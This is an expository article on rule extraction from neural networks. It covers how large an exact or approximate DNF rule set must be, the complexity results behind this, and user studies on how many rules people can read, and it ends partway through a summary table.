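# Extracting DNF rules from trained neural networks: when are the rule sets small enough to read?

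## What rule extraction produces, and why its size matters

Rule extraction translates a trained classifier into a list of if-then rules that a person can read. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class, for instance a loan application to "approve" or "refuse". A neural network is a classifier built from simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. A training procedure adjusts the many weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, so nobody writes down the network's behaviour. A person can inspect the weights, but reading them one at a time explains little, because the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others.

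Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as producing a description of the network that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". These two requirements conflict, and a very small network is enough to show how.

### One neuron, from truth table to two rules

For example, suppose a single neuron has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The neuron fires (outputs "true") when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2. Its truth table has 2³ = 8 rows, one for each combination of inputs.

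| x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Fires? | Term for this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | not x1 and x2 and x3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes | x1 and not x2 and not x3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes | x1 and not x2 and x3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes | x1 and x2 and not x3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes | x1 and x2 and x3 |

A *condition* (or "literal") is a yes-or-no statement about the input, or its negation, such as "x1 is true" or "x1 is false". A *term* joins conditions with AND. A *rule* is a term together with the class it predicts. Terms joined by OR make a *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) points out that each term in a DNF is a sufficient condition for the class. A reader can therefore check the terms one by one, and the answer is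 "true" if any of them holds.

The last column of the table gives the *full DNF*, which has one term for every input that the function maps to true. Each term mentions all the variables. Here the full DNF has five terms and fifteen conditions. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler treat this as the naive method of extraction, which runs the network on every possible input and writes down a rule for each "true". The result is exactly right, but they judge it to be typically "as hard to understand as the trained network itself".

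It is also repetitive. The four rows with x1 true cover every combination of x2 and x3, so the single condition x1 can replace their four terms. The remaining term, "not x1 and x2 and x3", doesn't need "not x1", because the neuron also fires when all three inputs are true. It does need both of the other conditions. For example, x2 alone would include the row 0, 1, 0, where the sum is only 1. A *prime implicant* is a term that guarantees "true" but would stop doing so if any one of its conditions were removed. This neuron has exactly two, "x1" and "x2 and x3".

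Together they form the *minimum DNF*, the DNF that computes the same function with the fewest terms. A single term would not be enough, because it would have to hold for both 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1. These disagree on every input, so the term could contain no conditions and would also hold for 0, 0, 0.

The neuron can be written as two rules and a default: it fires if x1 is true, fires if x2 and x3 are both true, and otherwise does not fire. The default is part of the *rule set*, which consists of all the extracted rules plus a procedure for handling inputs that match several rules or none. An input that matches both rules here causes no conflict because both predict the same class. A set with rules for several classes needs an order of priority or a vote to resolve conflicts.

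Craven worked through a slightly larger neuron, with five inputs weighted 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, which fires when the sum exceeds 9. It fires on eight of its 32 rows, so the full DNF has eight terms and forty conditions. Craven's three rules need nine conditions:

- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

In the second rule, x1 and x2 already bring the sum to 10, and with x5 false nothing can lower it. Without "not x5", the sum can drop to 6, which is too low to activate the neuron. Craven also noted that every network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes has an exact, finite rule set, because it has finitely many possible inputs. Such a network therefore always has an exact DNF, and only the DNF's length is uncertain.

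### Inputs that are not yes-or-no

Most data contain numbers, such as ages and blood values. A threshold turns a number into a condition such as "age is over 50". *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines rules in a way that covers such conditions. A rule has the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the statement φ holds for the input x, the statement ψ holds for the network's output N(x). In the simplest type, which Wurm calls propositional, φ combines intervals on single inputs.

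A numeric feature often needs more than one threshold. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) lists three rules for a breast-cancer data set, the first of which requires feature 0 to be above −269.8 and at most 186.8, and feature 1 to be at most 58.7. The three rules together use six conditions on five features. A categorical feature can also lead to several conditions, since one with k possible values normally enters a network as k separate yes-or-no inputs.

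So n, the number of variables in the DNF, can be much larger than the number of measurements. Ten measurements with three thresholds each give n = 30 and a truth table with 2³⁰ rows, about a billion. Most of those rows cannot occur because, for example, a value above 186.8 is also above −269.8, but 4¹⁰ of them, about a million, can.

Thresholds also make the rules less exact. Suppose a neuron takes two real numbers and fires when they add up to at least 1. Its boundary is a slanted line, but threshold rules mark out rectangles, and a finite number of rectangles can only follow a slanted line in steps. Finer steps match the network more closely but require more conditions. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a systematic review of 89 papers by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), reports that most published methods assume discrete inputs, so continuous inputs must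 be converted first. Part of a rule set's length therefore comes from the choice of thresholds, which is made before any extraction algorithm runs.

### Matching the network or matching the truth

*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network. *Accuracy* is the share on which they give the correct answer. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote both as probabilities over a test set. With f_R for the rules, f_N for the network and h for the correct answers:

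- fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))
- accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

Suppose we shorten the neuron's rule set to its first rule, "if x1, fire". The short version disagrees with the neuron on one of the eight rows (0, 1, 1), so its fidelity over all rows is 7/8. A DNF that disagrees with a function on at most a fraction ε of all inputs is an *ε-approximation* of that function, and here ε is 1/8. Fidelity also depends on how often each input occurs. If half the inputs seen in practice are 0, 1, 1, fidelity on the inputs seen in practice is only 1/2.

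Now suppose that the neuron is wrong on that row and the correct answer is "do not fire". Then the shortened rule is right on all eight rows, and restoring the second rule would raise fidelity but lower accuracy. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that it arose because researchers had confused two goals. Someone who uses the network only to get an accurate, readable classifier can ignore fidelity. But if the goal is to learn how the network behaves, one should ignore accuracy, because rules that correct the network's mistakes also hide them. The size problem is worst for this second goal, since one cannot drop a rule merely because the network would be more accurate without the behavior it describes.

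A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour on every input, and a *single-decision* explanation (often called "local") covers one. For the input 1, 1, 0, the single-decision explanation of the neuron is "because x1", which is one condition long whatever the rest of the function looks like. In *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions*, Jaakkola (2026) points out that a completely faithful global explanation must compute the same function as the model, so only its size can be improved. Of the 81 distinct methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 are global.

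### Where the methods came from, and what people want from them

Zhou dates the field to 1988, when Stephen Gallant, who was building expert systems on neural networks, published a routine that extracted rules from a simple network to explain the system's inferences. Many more methods followed in the 1990s. Thrun presented compact sets of symbolic rules as a remedy for networks that people could not understand in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that the full potential of networks might not be realised without some capacity for explanation. Interest then declined, but it revived when deep networks, which stack many layers of units, raised the same problem again. Yet only one of the fourteen algorithms that Hailesilassie (2016) tabulated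 in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* targeted deep networks.

The 1995 survey also supplied the classification that most later authors use. *Pedagogical* extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. For the three-input neuron, it would query all eight rows and derive rules from the outputs. With many inputs, querying every row is impractical, so the method has to choose its queries. The standard example is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). It uses queries to grow a decision tree that approximates the network. Because pedagogical methods don't use the network's internals, they work on any classifier.

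*Decompositional* extraction uses the weights or activations of the hidden units, the ones between input and output. It can find both prime implicants of the three-input neuron without a truth table, because the input with weight 2 reaches the threshold alone and the two inputs with weight 1 reach it together. For a network with several layers, the method writes rules for each unit and then substitutes the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rule. In an example of Craven's, the output fires if any of three hidden units does. The first stands for "x1 and x2", the second for "x2 and x3 and x4", and the third for "x5", so substitution gives a DNF with three terms.

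Craven objected that decompositional methods treat hidden units as on-off switches, although trained units often take intermediate values. He also observed that the extracted rule sets tend to grow with the size of the network even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated, which means the method itself causes the growth. Craven's thesis calls pedagogical methods "global" and decompositional methods "local", which can mislead readers used to newer work. *Eclectic* methods combine the pedagogical and decompositional approaches by examining the hidden units but writing rules directly from inputs to outputs.

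People extract rules for several purposes, which tolerate different amounts of error. A rough rule set may be enough for two that Craven lists, discovering unsuspected patterns in data and designing better input features. Checking a medical classifier before trusting it requires more accurate rules. Hailesilassie mentions hazard mitigation, traceability and verification, and Wurm points to certification in safety-critical settings such as autonomous driving and power grids. An engineer who debugs or certifies a model from its rules also relies on them for rare inputs, and trimming a rule set to its most frequently used rules removes the rules for those inputs first.

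### The objection

Wurm's ideal rule set is always correct about the network, covers every input, is small, and can be found efficiently. The usual objection to DNF extraction is that no method can achieve all four, because a faithful DNF may be too long to read and the shortest one too hard to find. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) raises this objection about deep networks, for which extraction can produce very complicated rules and scales badly to complex inputs. The objection was already familiar in 1996, when Craven cited four earlier studies as evidence that descriptions built from AND-rules are often very large and incomprehensible.

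The objection combines three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

The full DNF is often huge, with up to 2ⁿ terms for n variables, but this rarely matters because much of that length may come from the format. For example, adding 27 inputs with weight 0 to the three-input neuron doesn't change its output, but it increases the full DNF from five terms to 671,088,640. The minimum DNF still has two terms.

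The smallest DNF that matches the network exactly may be huge. The size then comes from the function the network computes, and no extraction algorithm can produce a smaller exact DNF over the same conditions. For example, the function that is true when an odd number of its n inputs are true needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. The theory does not establish whether networks trained on real tasks compute anything similar. If they do, the options are to accept lower fidelity or to use another format, such as M-of-N rules, which fire when at least M of N listed conditions hold.

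**The minimum DNF takes too much computation to find.** Even a short DNF may be hard to find. Each variable can appear in a term plainly, appear negated, or be absent, so n variables give 3ⁿ candidate terms, which is 27 for three variables and about 200 trillion for thirty. Cleverer search helps only so far, because finding the smallest DNF is NP-complete even given the whole truth table. This means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues give a simpler proof of the NP-completeness result than the original one in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*.

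Deciding whether a short equivalent formula exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the input is a formula instead of a truth table, a result Jaakkola credits to Christopher Umans. Even checking a candidate is hard, because it must agree with the original on every input. Zhou reports a proof by Mostefa Golea that extracting rules from a network and learning them directly from the data are both NP-hard in many cases.

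These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every function, unless some widely held conjectures fail, but methods may still do well on the functions that training tends to produce. The results also make long rule sets hard to interpret. If an extraction program returns 4,000 rules, the function may need 4,000 terms, or the program may have missed a DNF with forty. For the three-input neuron, finding two rows that no single term could cover together was enough to prove that two terms are necessary. A similar argument is needed to show that the 4,000 rules are due to the network rather than the extraction program.

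## Decide how large a rule set its readers can use

Whether 4,000 rules are too many depends on what someone wants to do with them. A reader may want to predict the model's output by hand, check an output it has already given, or ask how the output would change if part of the input were different. An auditor may want to search the rules for a fault.

These tasks take different amounts of reading. A reader can confirm that a DNF is true by finding one matching term, but has to check every term to confirm that it is false. To see that the three-input neuron doesn't fire on 0, 1, 0, for example, a reader must find a false condition in each of its two rules. A what-if question takes two evaluations, one on the original input and one on the changed input. An auditor has to read every rule and, if the set has rules for several classes, compare the rules in pairs to find contradictions. Eighteen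 rules form 153 pairs, and 4,000 rules form almost 8 million.

Predicting, checking and answering what-if questions all depend on *simulatability*, a person's ability to step through the model's computation in a reasonable time. Most experiments measure this ability. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) distinguishes these tasks from goals like noticing when a system is about to make a mistake. Those goals ultimately matter more, but they are harder to test because all participants need the same background knowledge.

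### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, wrote small rule sets by hand and varied their size and content. The rules were for recommending food (the "recipe" version) or drugs (the "clinical" version) to imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants read a few observations about an alien and then predicted the recommendation, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one observation would change the recommendation.

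One experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of categories in each line's output (2 or 5). Another introduced 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts (combinations of conditions that recur in the rules). Each concept was either named and defined separately or written out wherever it occurred. A third varied how often the relevant observations appeared. A line could contain several terms joined by OR, so ten lines can amount to more than ten rules.

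The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each combination of experiment and version. They kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and did not stall on a question, so the results describe people who could follow such rules after a short tutorial. The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers.

| Change | Clinical (seconds) | Recipe (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
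| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more output category | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| What-if question instead of prediction (size experiment) | +21.0 | +13.7 |

Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Lage and colleagues conclude that intermediate concepts burden readers most, followed by size and then repetition. According to the paper's text, size had a statistically significant effect in the recipe version, but the p-values in the table indicate that it was the clinical version.

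The ranking also depends partly on the study's design. According to the technical report *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply. An extra concept was therefore bound to add more time than an extra line.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question did affect it significantly. In the clinical version of the size experiment, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a quarter of the odds of making a correct prediction. In the recipe version, they were less than a fifth.

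A decompositional method can shorten its output by giving each hidden unit a name, such as "h1 means x1 and x2", and writing the final rules in terms of h1. This may make the rules slower to read, since readers in this experiment were faster when the rules spelled the combination out. However, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, and a name that recurs in twenty rules might be worth learning.

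### Wording, layout and memory

Many researchers assume that DNF is the easiest logical form for people to follow. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* with 25 participants, who each answered 60 questions about simulated agents. The agents drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game. Each question described a situation and gave a logical statement of when the agent takes a certain action, and the participant decided whether the agent would take it. The statements were in several forms, including DNF, an AND of ORs, and decision diagrams.

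Participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. Longer formulas made them slower and less confident but had no measurable effect on accuracy, as in the alien experiments. The structure that defines DNF had no significant effect on accuracy, time or confidence. A study of 25 people can't prove that the forms are equally readable, but it gives no reason to choose DNF for readability alone. However, many participants liked being able to stop early with a DNF.

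Booth and colleagues had also planned to test a form that is in effect the full DNF, but dropped it because participants in pilot studies were unwilling to engage with such long formulas.

Participants had more trouble with negation than with the form of the formulas. When the researchers asked which connectives were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of". Participants were also less accurate on formulas with many negated connectives, but that result is weak by itself because it comes from one of 24 tests and has a p-value of 0.046. A DNF negates only single conditions, so its terms never contain "none of", but the default applies when none of the rules match, so readers may need it spelled out.

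Readers can also misread "and". "Students and pensioners travel free" covers anyone who is either, but a term covers only inputs that meet all its conditions. Booth and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by writing "both of" or "all of" instead.

A better layout can save readers more time than cutting several rules. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, recruited 338 people online and showed them 18 rules over eight features, with at most three conditions per rule. The rules came from diabetes data, but they renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease because pilot participants had guessed answers by intuition. One group read the rules as ordinary text. Three other groups saw each feature in its own column, with words, small graphics or both.

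In a typical question, readers had to find the most common prediction among the rules that match a person with high calcium. Readers of plain text needed more than 40 seconds, and the column layouts cut this by 18 to 19 seconds. Accuracy was close to 100% in every group. Once the features were aligned, graphics made little difference. On the reverse question, where readers had to find what the rules for a given risk level had in common, columns saved 7 to 11 seconds. By the estimates from the alien experiments, roughly 16 to 18 extra lines would add 18 seconds, although the tasks differ.

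All these participants had the rules in front of them. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also tested recall, using explanations of two real neural networks. One network classified wines by quality and the other mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six features. The 340 participants learned from a decision tree that approximated the network, from a list of feature weights, or from both. In 27,600 trials, they predicted the network's output or changed a feature to alter it.

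Participants' prediction accuracy fell significantly when they had to recall rules from memory, but not when they had to recall weights. A size limit measured with the rules in view is therefore too high for a nurse who has to remember them. Weights were more helpful than rules for wine, where the features' effects are roughly proportional to their values, while rules were more helpful for mushrooms. If a network mostly adds up evidence, M-of-N rules may suit it better than even a short DNF.

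### Preference and trust are poor guides to size

Asking people which rules they prefer gives different results from asking them to use the rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected about 3,000 judgments of learned rules from 390 people in four subject areas for *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). They found no preference for shorter rules, and in two areas people preferred longer ones.

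This doesn't contradict the timing experiments, because Fürnkranz and colleagues were measuring *plausibility*, which they define as how likely people are to accept a model as an explanation. They distinguish it from *comprehensibility*, which they define by how few mistakes people make in applying a model to new cases. For example, people can easily apply a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days, but they are unlikely to believe it. The researchers relate their result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce the number of inputs it covers, so a longer rule may seem more convincing while explaining less of the model's behaviour.

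Trust also depends on format. One could write the three-input neuron as its two rules or as an equivalent points score that uses its weights. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman gave people a single model in both formats. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the score had fractional coefficients, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the DNF. A format that looks easy can therefore lead people to check less.

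*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) reports an experiment comparing the decisions people made when using a black-box model and when using an interpretable one, accounting for their prior beliefs. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than the available information justified. The amount of overreliance varied between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable. Anyone evaluating short rules therefore needs to test whether readers notice when the rules are wrong.

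### What the number of rules leaves out

Researchers commonly measure comprehensibility by the number of rules, their length or the depth of a tree. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's objection in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. The later experiments partly answer this objection, since larger rule sets took longer to use. But they also show that size is a crude measure, because in the alien experiments one intermediate concept added as much time as five or six lines.

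A count also doesn't reflect the order of the rules. In an ordered list, a rule applies only if all earlier rules fail, so a reader who wants to understand the tenth rule has to keep nine others in mind. In a list of s rules, understanding one rule involves (s + 1)/2 rules on average, counting the rule itself. *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* (Sabbatini, 2026) includes this factor in the neutral version of its formula, where total effort is the number of rules times the average effort per rule, multiplied by (s + 1)/2 if the rules are ordered.

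Sabbatini applied the formula to several rule sets that classify iris flowers with the same boundaries. Three ordered rules scored 16, five ordered rules scored 24, and five unordered rules scored 18. These examples show that rule sets of the same size can score differently, but they don't measure readers' effort because Sabbatini did not test the formula on people.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues, in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, propose counting the operations needed to work out one output, and ran a study with 1,000 participants on prediction and what-if tasks. Counting operations makes sense for trees, because a balanced decision tree with 64 leaves corresponds to 64 rules, but a reader who follows one path makes only six comparisons. A reader given the same rules as an unsorted list may have to look through most of them. An operation count is of little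 use for auditing, however, because an auditor must inspect all 64 paths.

Even as a rough measure, a rule count needs a threshold, and the experiments provide only a partial one. The largest rule set that unaided readers used in them had 18 rules, with at most 54 conditions in total, and the alien experiments stopped at ten lines. Readers of the 18 rules were almost always right, so nobody has yet found the size at which readers begin to fail. If the timing estimates are extended in a straight line, readers would take about a minute and a half longer per question with 100 lines than with ten, but the estimates may not hold so far outside the tested range.

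Some researchers justify a limit on the number of rules by citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. That figure is relevant to remembering rules, but it is a weak basis for limiting a printed list, which readers can search without memorising.

### Querying rules instead of reading them

An auditor may need far more rules than a person can read, because removing rare rules could hide the fault. Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026), in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic*, built software for examining rule sets this large. They tried it on a random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote) that recognises the movements of fishing vessels. Its 100 trees gave 9,939 distinct rules.

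The software first found 113 contradictory rules and 311 that more general rules already covered. Removing them shortened the set by only 4%, to 9,515 rules, and changed accuracy from 99.33% to 99.35%. The analyst then works from charts that show how often each feature and range of values appears in the rules for each class. The analyst can also filter the rules into smaller groups, such as all rules for one type of movement that don't use the distance to port.

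Five experts assessed the approach. Four were machine-learning specialists who reviewed slides. The fifth, an epidemiologist, spent an hour and a half with the researchers examining a model of COVID-19 cases in Spain, and noticed that it treated each week's case level separately and did not account for whether cases were rising or falling. This fault appears in the pattern across many rules, so reading individual rules might not have revealed it.

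This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one guided session. The epidemiologist needed the researchers' help to interpret the displays, and nobody measured how many faults the experts missed. One specialist pointed out that the software treats rules in isolation, although the forest's output depends on a weighted vote. A language model could let people ask about the rules in ordinary English, but none of these experiments tested this, and someone would have to check its answers against the rules.

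### Choosing and testing a limit

The limit should come before the extraction. Otherwise it is tempting to declare whatever the program returns readable.

The definition of the reader's task should include a question they must be able to answer, such as "Would this application still fail if the income were higher?", and state whether they will have the rules in view. If several groups will use the rules, the size limit should suit the group with the hardest task.

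The provisional size limits below stay close to what researchers have tested. The limit of three conditions in every row comes from the layout experiment.

| Task | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predict or check an output, with the rules in view | 18 | 3 |
| Answer what-if questions, with the rules in view | 10 | 3 |
| Use the rules from memory | fewer than 10, with no tested figure | 3 |
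| Search for faults with software | 18 per filtered group, with no limit on the total | 3 |

As a general limit, the experiments support at most 18 rules with at most three conditions each. Both numbers are necessary because 18 terms from a full DNF over 30 variables would meet the limit on rules but contain 540 conditions. If a faithful rule set exceeds the limit, the options are a different format, software, or a shorter set with its fidelity stated.

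**A rule set should be tested with the people who will use it.** Readers should see the rules laid out in columns and work through inputs they haven't seen, including rare inputs, inputs that match several rules and inputs that match none. The test should record both time and mistakes, and compare the results with those of a group that has no rules. Some questions should involve inputs on which the rules and the network disagree, with enough other evidence for a careful reader to become suspicious. For an audit, the test should also include a few planted faults and a count of how many the readers find.

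It takes fewer questions to show that readers misapply a rule set than to show that they apply it reliably. Readers who get 5% of questions wrong still have about a 5% chance of answering 60 in a row correctly (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 correct answers in a row. Both figures assume that answers are independent, so they should come from many readers.

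## Estimate how many terms the DNF needs

A limit of 18 rules is useful only if some DNF within that limit matches the network. If an extraction program returns a longer DNF, it may have missed a shorter one. For a few kinds of function, mathematicians have found how many terms the minimum DNF has, and some of their arguments can also be applied to a real network before extracting any rules.

### Parity, the worst case

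The full DNF of a function with n inputs can have up to 2ⁿ terms, but the minimum DNF never needs more than half that many. *The Shortest Disjunctive Normal Form of a Random Boolean Function* (Pippenger, 2003) proves this by splitting the truth table into 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of rows that differ only in the last input. Each pair needs at most one term. If both rows are true, the term leaves out the last input. If only one is true, the term matches only that row, and if neither is true, the pair needs no term.

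Parity, the function that is true when an odd number of its n inputs are true, needs all 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. Jukna (2012) gives the standard proof in *Our Adversary*. If a term left out an input, flipping that input would make the odd count even without affecting the term, so the term would also hold where parity is false. Every term must therefore mention all n inputs, so it covers only one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ truth-table rows where parity is true.

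With 20 inputs, parity needs 524,288 terms of 20 conditions each. Its full DNF is already its minimum DNF.

### Majority, which one neuron can compute

Majority is true when at least half of the inputs are true. A single neuron computes it by giving every input a weight of 1. With 21 inputs, the neuron fires when at least 11 are true. This happens on exactly half of the rows of the truth table, so the full DNF has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 terms.

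The minimum DNF has 352,716 terms. A term that covers an input with exactly 11 true values must require all 11, because if it left one out, it would also cover an input with only ten. But a term that requires those 11 cannot cover any other input with exactly 11 true values. Each such input therefore needs its own term, and there are C(21, 11) = 352,716 ways to choose 11 inputs out of 21. These terms are also sufficient, since any input with more than 11 true values satisfies several of them.

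Majority is *monotone*, meaning that changing an input from false to true never changes the output from true to false. Jukna notes that a monotone function has a unique DNF made up of its prime implicants, none of which can be left out. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, cite a theorem by Willard Quine that no monotone function of n inputs needs more terms than majority. The same limit applies to any single neuron, because replacing the inputs that have negative weights with their negations makes the neuron monotone without changing the number of terms. So a neuron with 21 inputs never needs more than 352,716 terms. The three-input neuron needs two terms, one fewer than the maximum for three inputs.

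A function can therefore be very simple for a network and still have a very long DNF. (Written as one counting rule, "at least 11 of these 21", majority takes a single line.)

### When every one of several requirements has alternatives

Suppose a bank approves applicants who meet at least one of three requirements in each of ten categories. This rule is an AND of ten ORs, a form called *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), and it uses 30 conditions. A small network can compute it with ten hidden neurons, one per category, and an output neuron that fires when all ten do.

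A DNF has to list every way to qualify. Each term contains one requirement from each of the ten categories, and each category has three requirements, so the DNF has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 terms. *On converting CNF to DNF* (Miltersen, Radhakrishnan and Wegener, 2003) points out that this exponential growth is unavoidable when the ORs share no variables.

They also show that the DNF can be much larger when the ORs share variables. For example, a function might divide 20 inputs into five groups of four and require an odd number of true inputs in every group. A CNF for this function needs only 40 ORs, eight for each group. The minimum DNF has 8⁵ = 32,768 terms, because every way to satisfy one group combines with every way to satisfy the others. In general, for any fixed δ above zero, a CNF on n inputs can require a DNF with 2^((1−δ)n) terms even when the number of ORs is only proportional to n.

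These cases are easily fixed by writing rules for the other class. An applicant is refused if they fail all three requirements in some category, so ten rules with three conditions each describe every refusal, and the default is "approve". That is within the reading limit. Likewise, the 32,768 terms shrink to 40 if the rules describe when the output is false. Estimating the size for both classes is therefore worthwhile. Switching classes doesn't help with parity, or with majority on an odd number of inputs, because both classes need the same number of terms.

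### A random function

Another benchmark is a function whose truth table is filled in by coin flips. Pippenger proves that such a function of n inputs needs at least about 2ⁿ/(log n · log log n) terms on average, with logarithms to base 2, and that about 1.54 times this number is enough. For 20 inputs the lower bound is roughly 115,000 terms, about a fifth of what parity needs.

That figure is only a rough guide. Pippenger warns that none of these formulas suit functions with fewer than about 20 inputs and that the error in the new upper bound shrinks extremely slowly as n grows.

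A direct count is more reliable for 20 inputs. A term that leaves out five of them covers 32 rows, and the DNF can use it only if all 32 are true, which has a probability of 1 in 2³² in a random table. There are about 508 million terms of this size, so a random function has only 0.12 usable ones on average. At least 88% of random functions therefore have no usable term that covers more than 16 rows. About 524,288 rows are true, so these functions need at least about 33,000 terms.

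With very few inputs, we can simply count all the functions. Wolfram Science's *[Boolean] formula sizes* gives the number of terms needed by each of the 65,536 functions of four inputs:

| Terms in the minimum DNF | Functions of four inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 1,804 |
| 3 | 13,472 |
| 4 | 28,904 |
| 5 | 17,032 |
| 6 | 3,704 |
| 7 | 512 |
| 8 | 26 |

A Boolean function of four variables needs 4.13 DNF terms on average, and about 91% of these functions need three, four or five. Only 26 need the maximum of eight, including parity and its negation.

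### How much shorter an approximate DNF can be

Extraction rarely needs to be perfect, and allowing some errors can reduce the number of terms. How quickly the number falls depends heavily on the function.

Majority needs far fewer terms if the DNF only has to approximate it. In *Approximation by DNF*, O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) proved that for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, some DNF with 2^O(√n) terms is an ε-approximation of majority. Here, 2^O(√n) means 2 to the power of a constant times √n, where the constant depends on ε. They also proved that a much shorter DNF can't achieve this.

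A calculation for 21 inputs shows where the saving comes from. Each DNF joins randomly drawn terms with OR, and each term requires a fixed number of inputs to be true. The table gives the average agreement with majority over all rows.

| Terms | Conditions per term | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 74% |
| 130 | 6 | 83% |
| 1,500 | 8 | 89% |
| 352,716 (the exact DNF) | 11 | 100% |

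With 1,500 terms, nearly nine tenths of the errors are on rows with ten or eleven true inputs, where the vote is closest. An exact DNF needs most of its length to get these rows right. Sixteen terms are within the limit of 18, although they have four conditions each instead of three. They agree with the neuron on about three quarters of all rows, compared with 59% for the single rule "if x1, fire". A careful choice of terms may do better than a random one, but these figures suggest how much accuracy a readable DNF loses.

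Parity also needs fewer terms if the DNF only has to approximate it, as Blais and Tan showed with an explicit construction. Suppose we split 20 inputs into two halves of ten and use the rule "the first half or the second half has an even number of true inputs". When the total number of true inputs is odd, one half must have an even count, so the rule is true whenever parity is true. When the total is even, the rule is wrong only if both halves have even counts, which happens on a quarter of all rows. Each half needs 512 terms of ten conditions, so the approximation uses 1,024 terms, while exact parity needs 524,288.

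Also splitting the inputs in a second way reduces the error to one eighth of the rows, but raises the number of terms to 32,768. The general formula for the number of terms, with n inputs and error ε, is 2^((1−2ε)n). For 20 inputs and ε = 0.1 it gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536, although the construction as described matches the formula exactly only when 2ε is a power of one half. Blais and Tan also proved lower bounds, which imply that any DNF agreeing with parity on 90% of these rows has at least 4,129 terms. Approximating parity therefore takes far fewer terms than computing it exactly, but still far too many to read.

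Almost all other functions benefit much less. There are 3ⁿ possible terms, so specifying one takes at most about 1.6n bits. A random truth table contains 2ⁿ bits of information, and a DNF with too few terms cannot encode all of it. Allowing a fixed share of errors reduces the information needed only by a constant factor. Blais and Tan use this argument to prove a lower bound on the number of terms proportional to 2ⁿ/n. For 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, the bound implies that a random function needs at least about 16,800 terms on average. They also prove that a number of terms proportional to 2ⁿ/log n is enough to approximate any function.

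The results so far are as follows, leaving out constant factors in the random function's row.

| Function of n inputs | Minimum DNF | ε-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 2^((1−2ε)n) is enough |
| Majority | C(n, n/2), with n/2 rounded up | 2^O(√n) |
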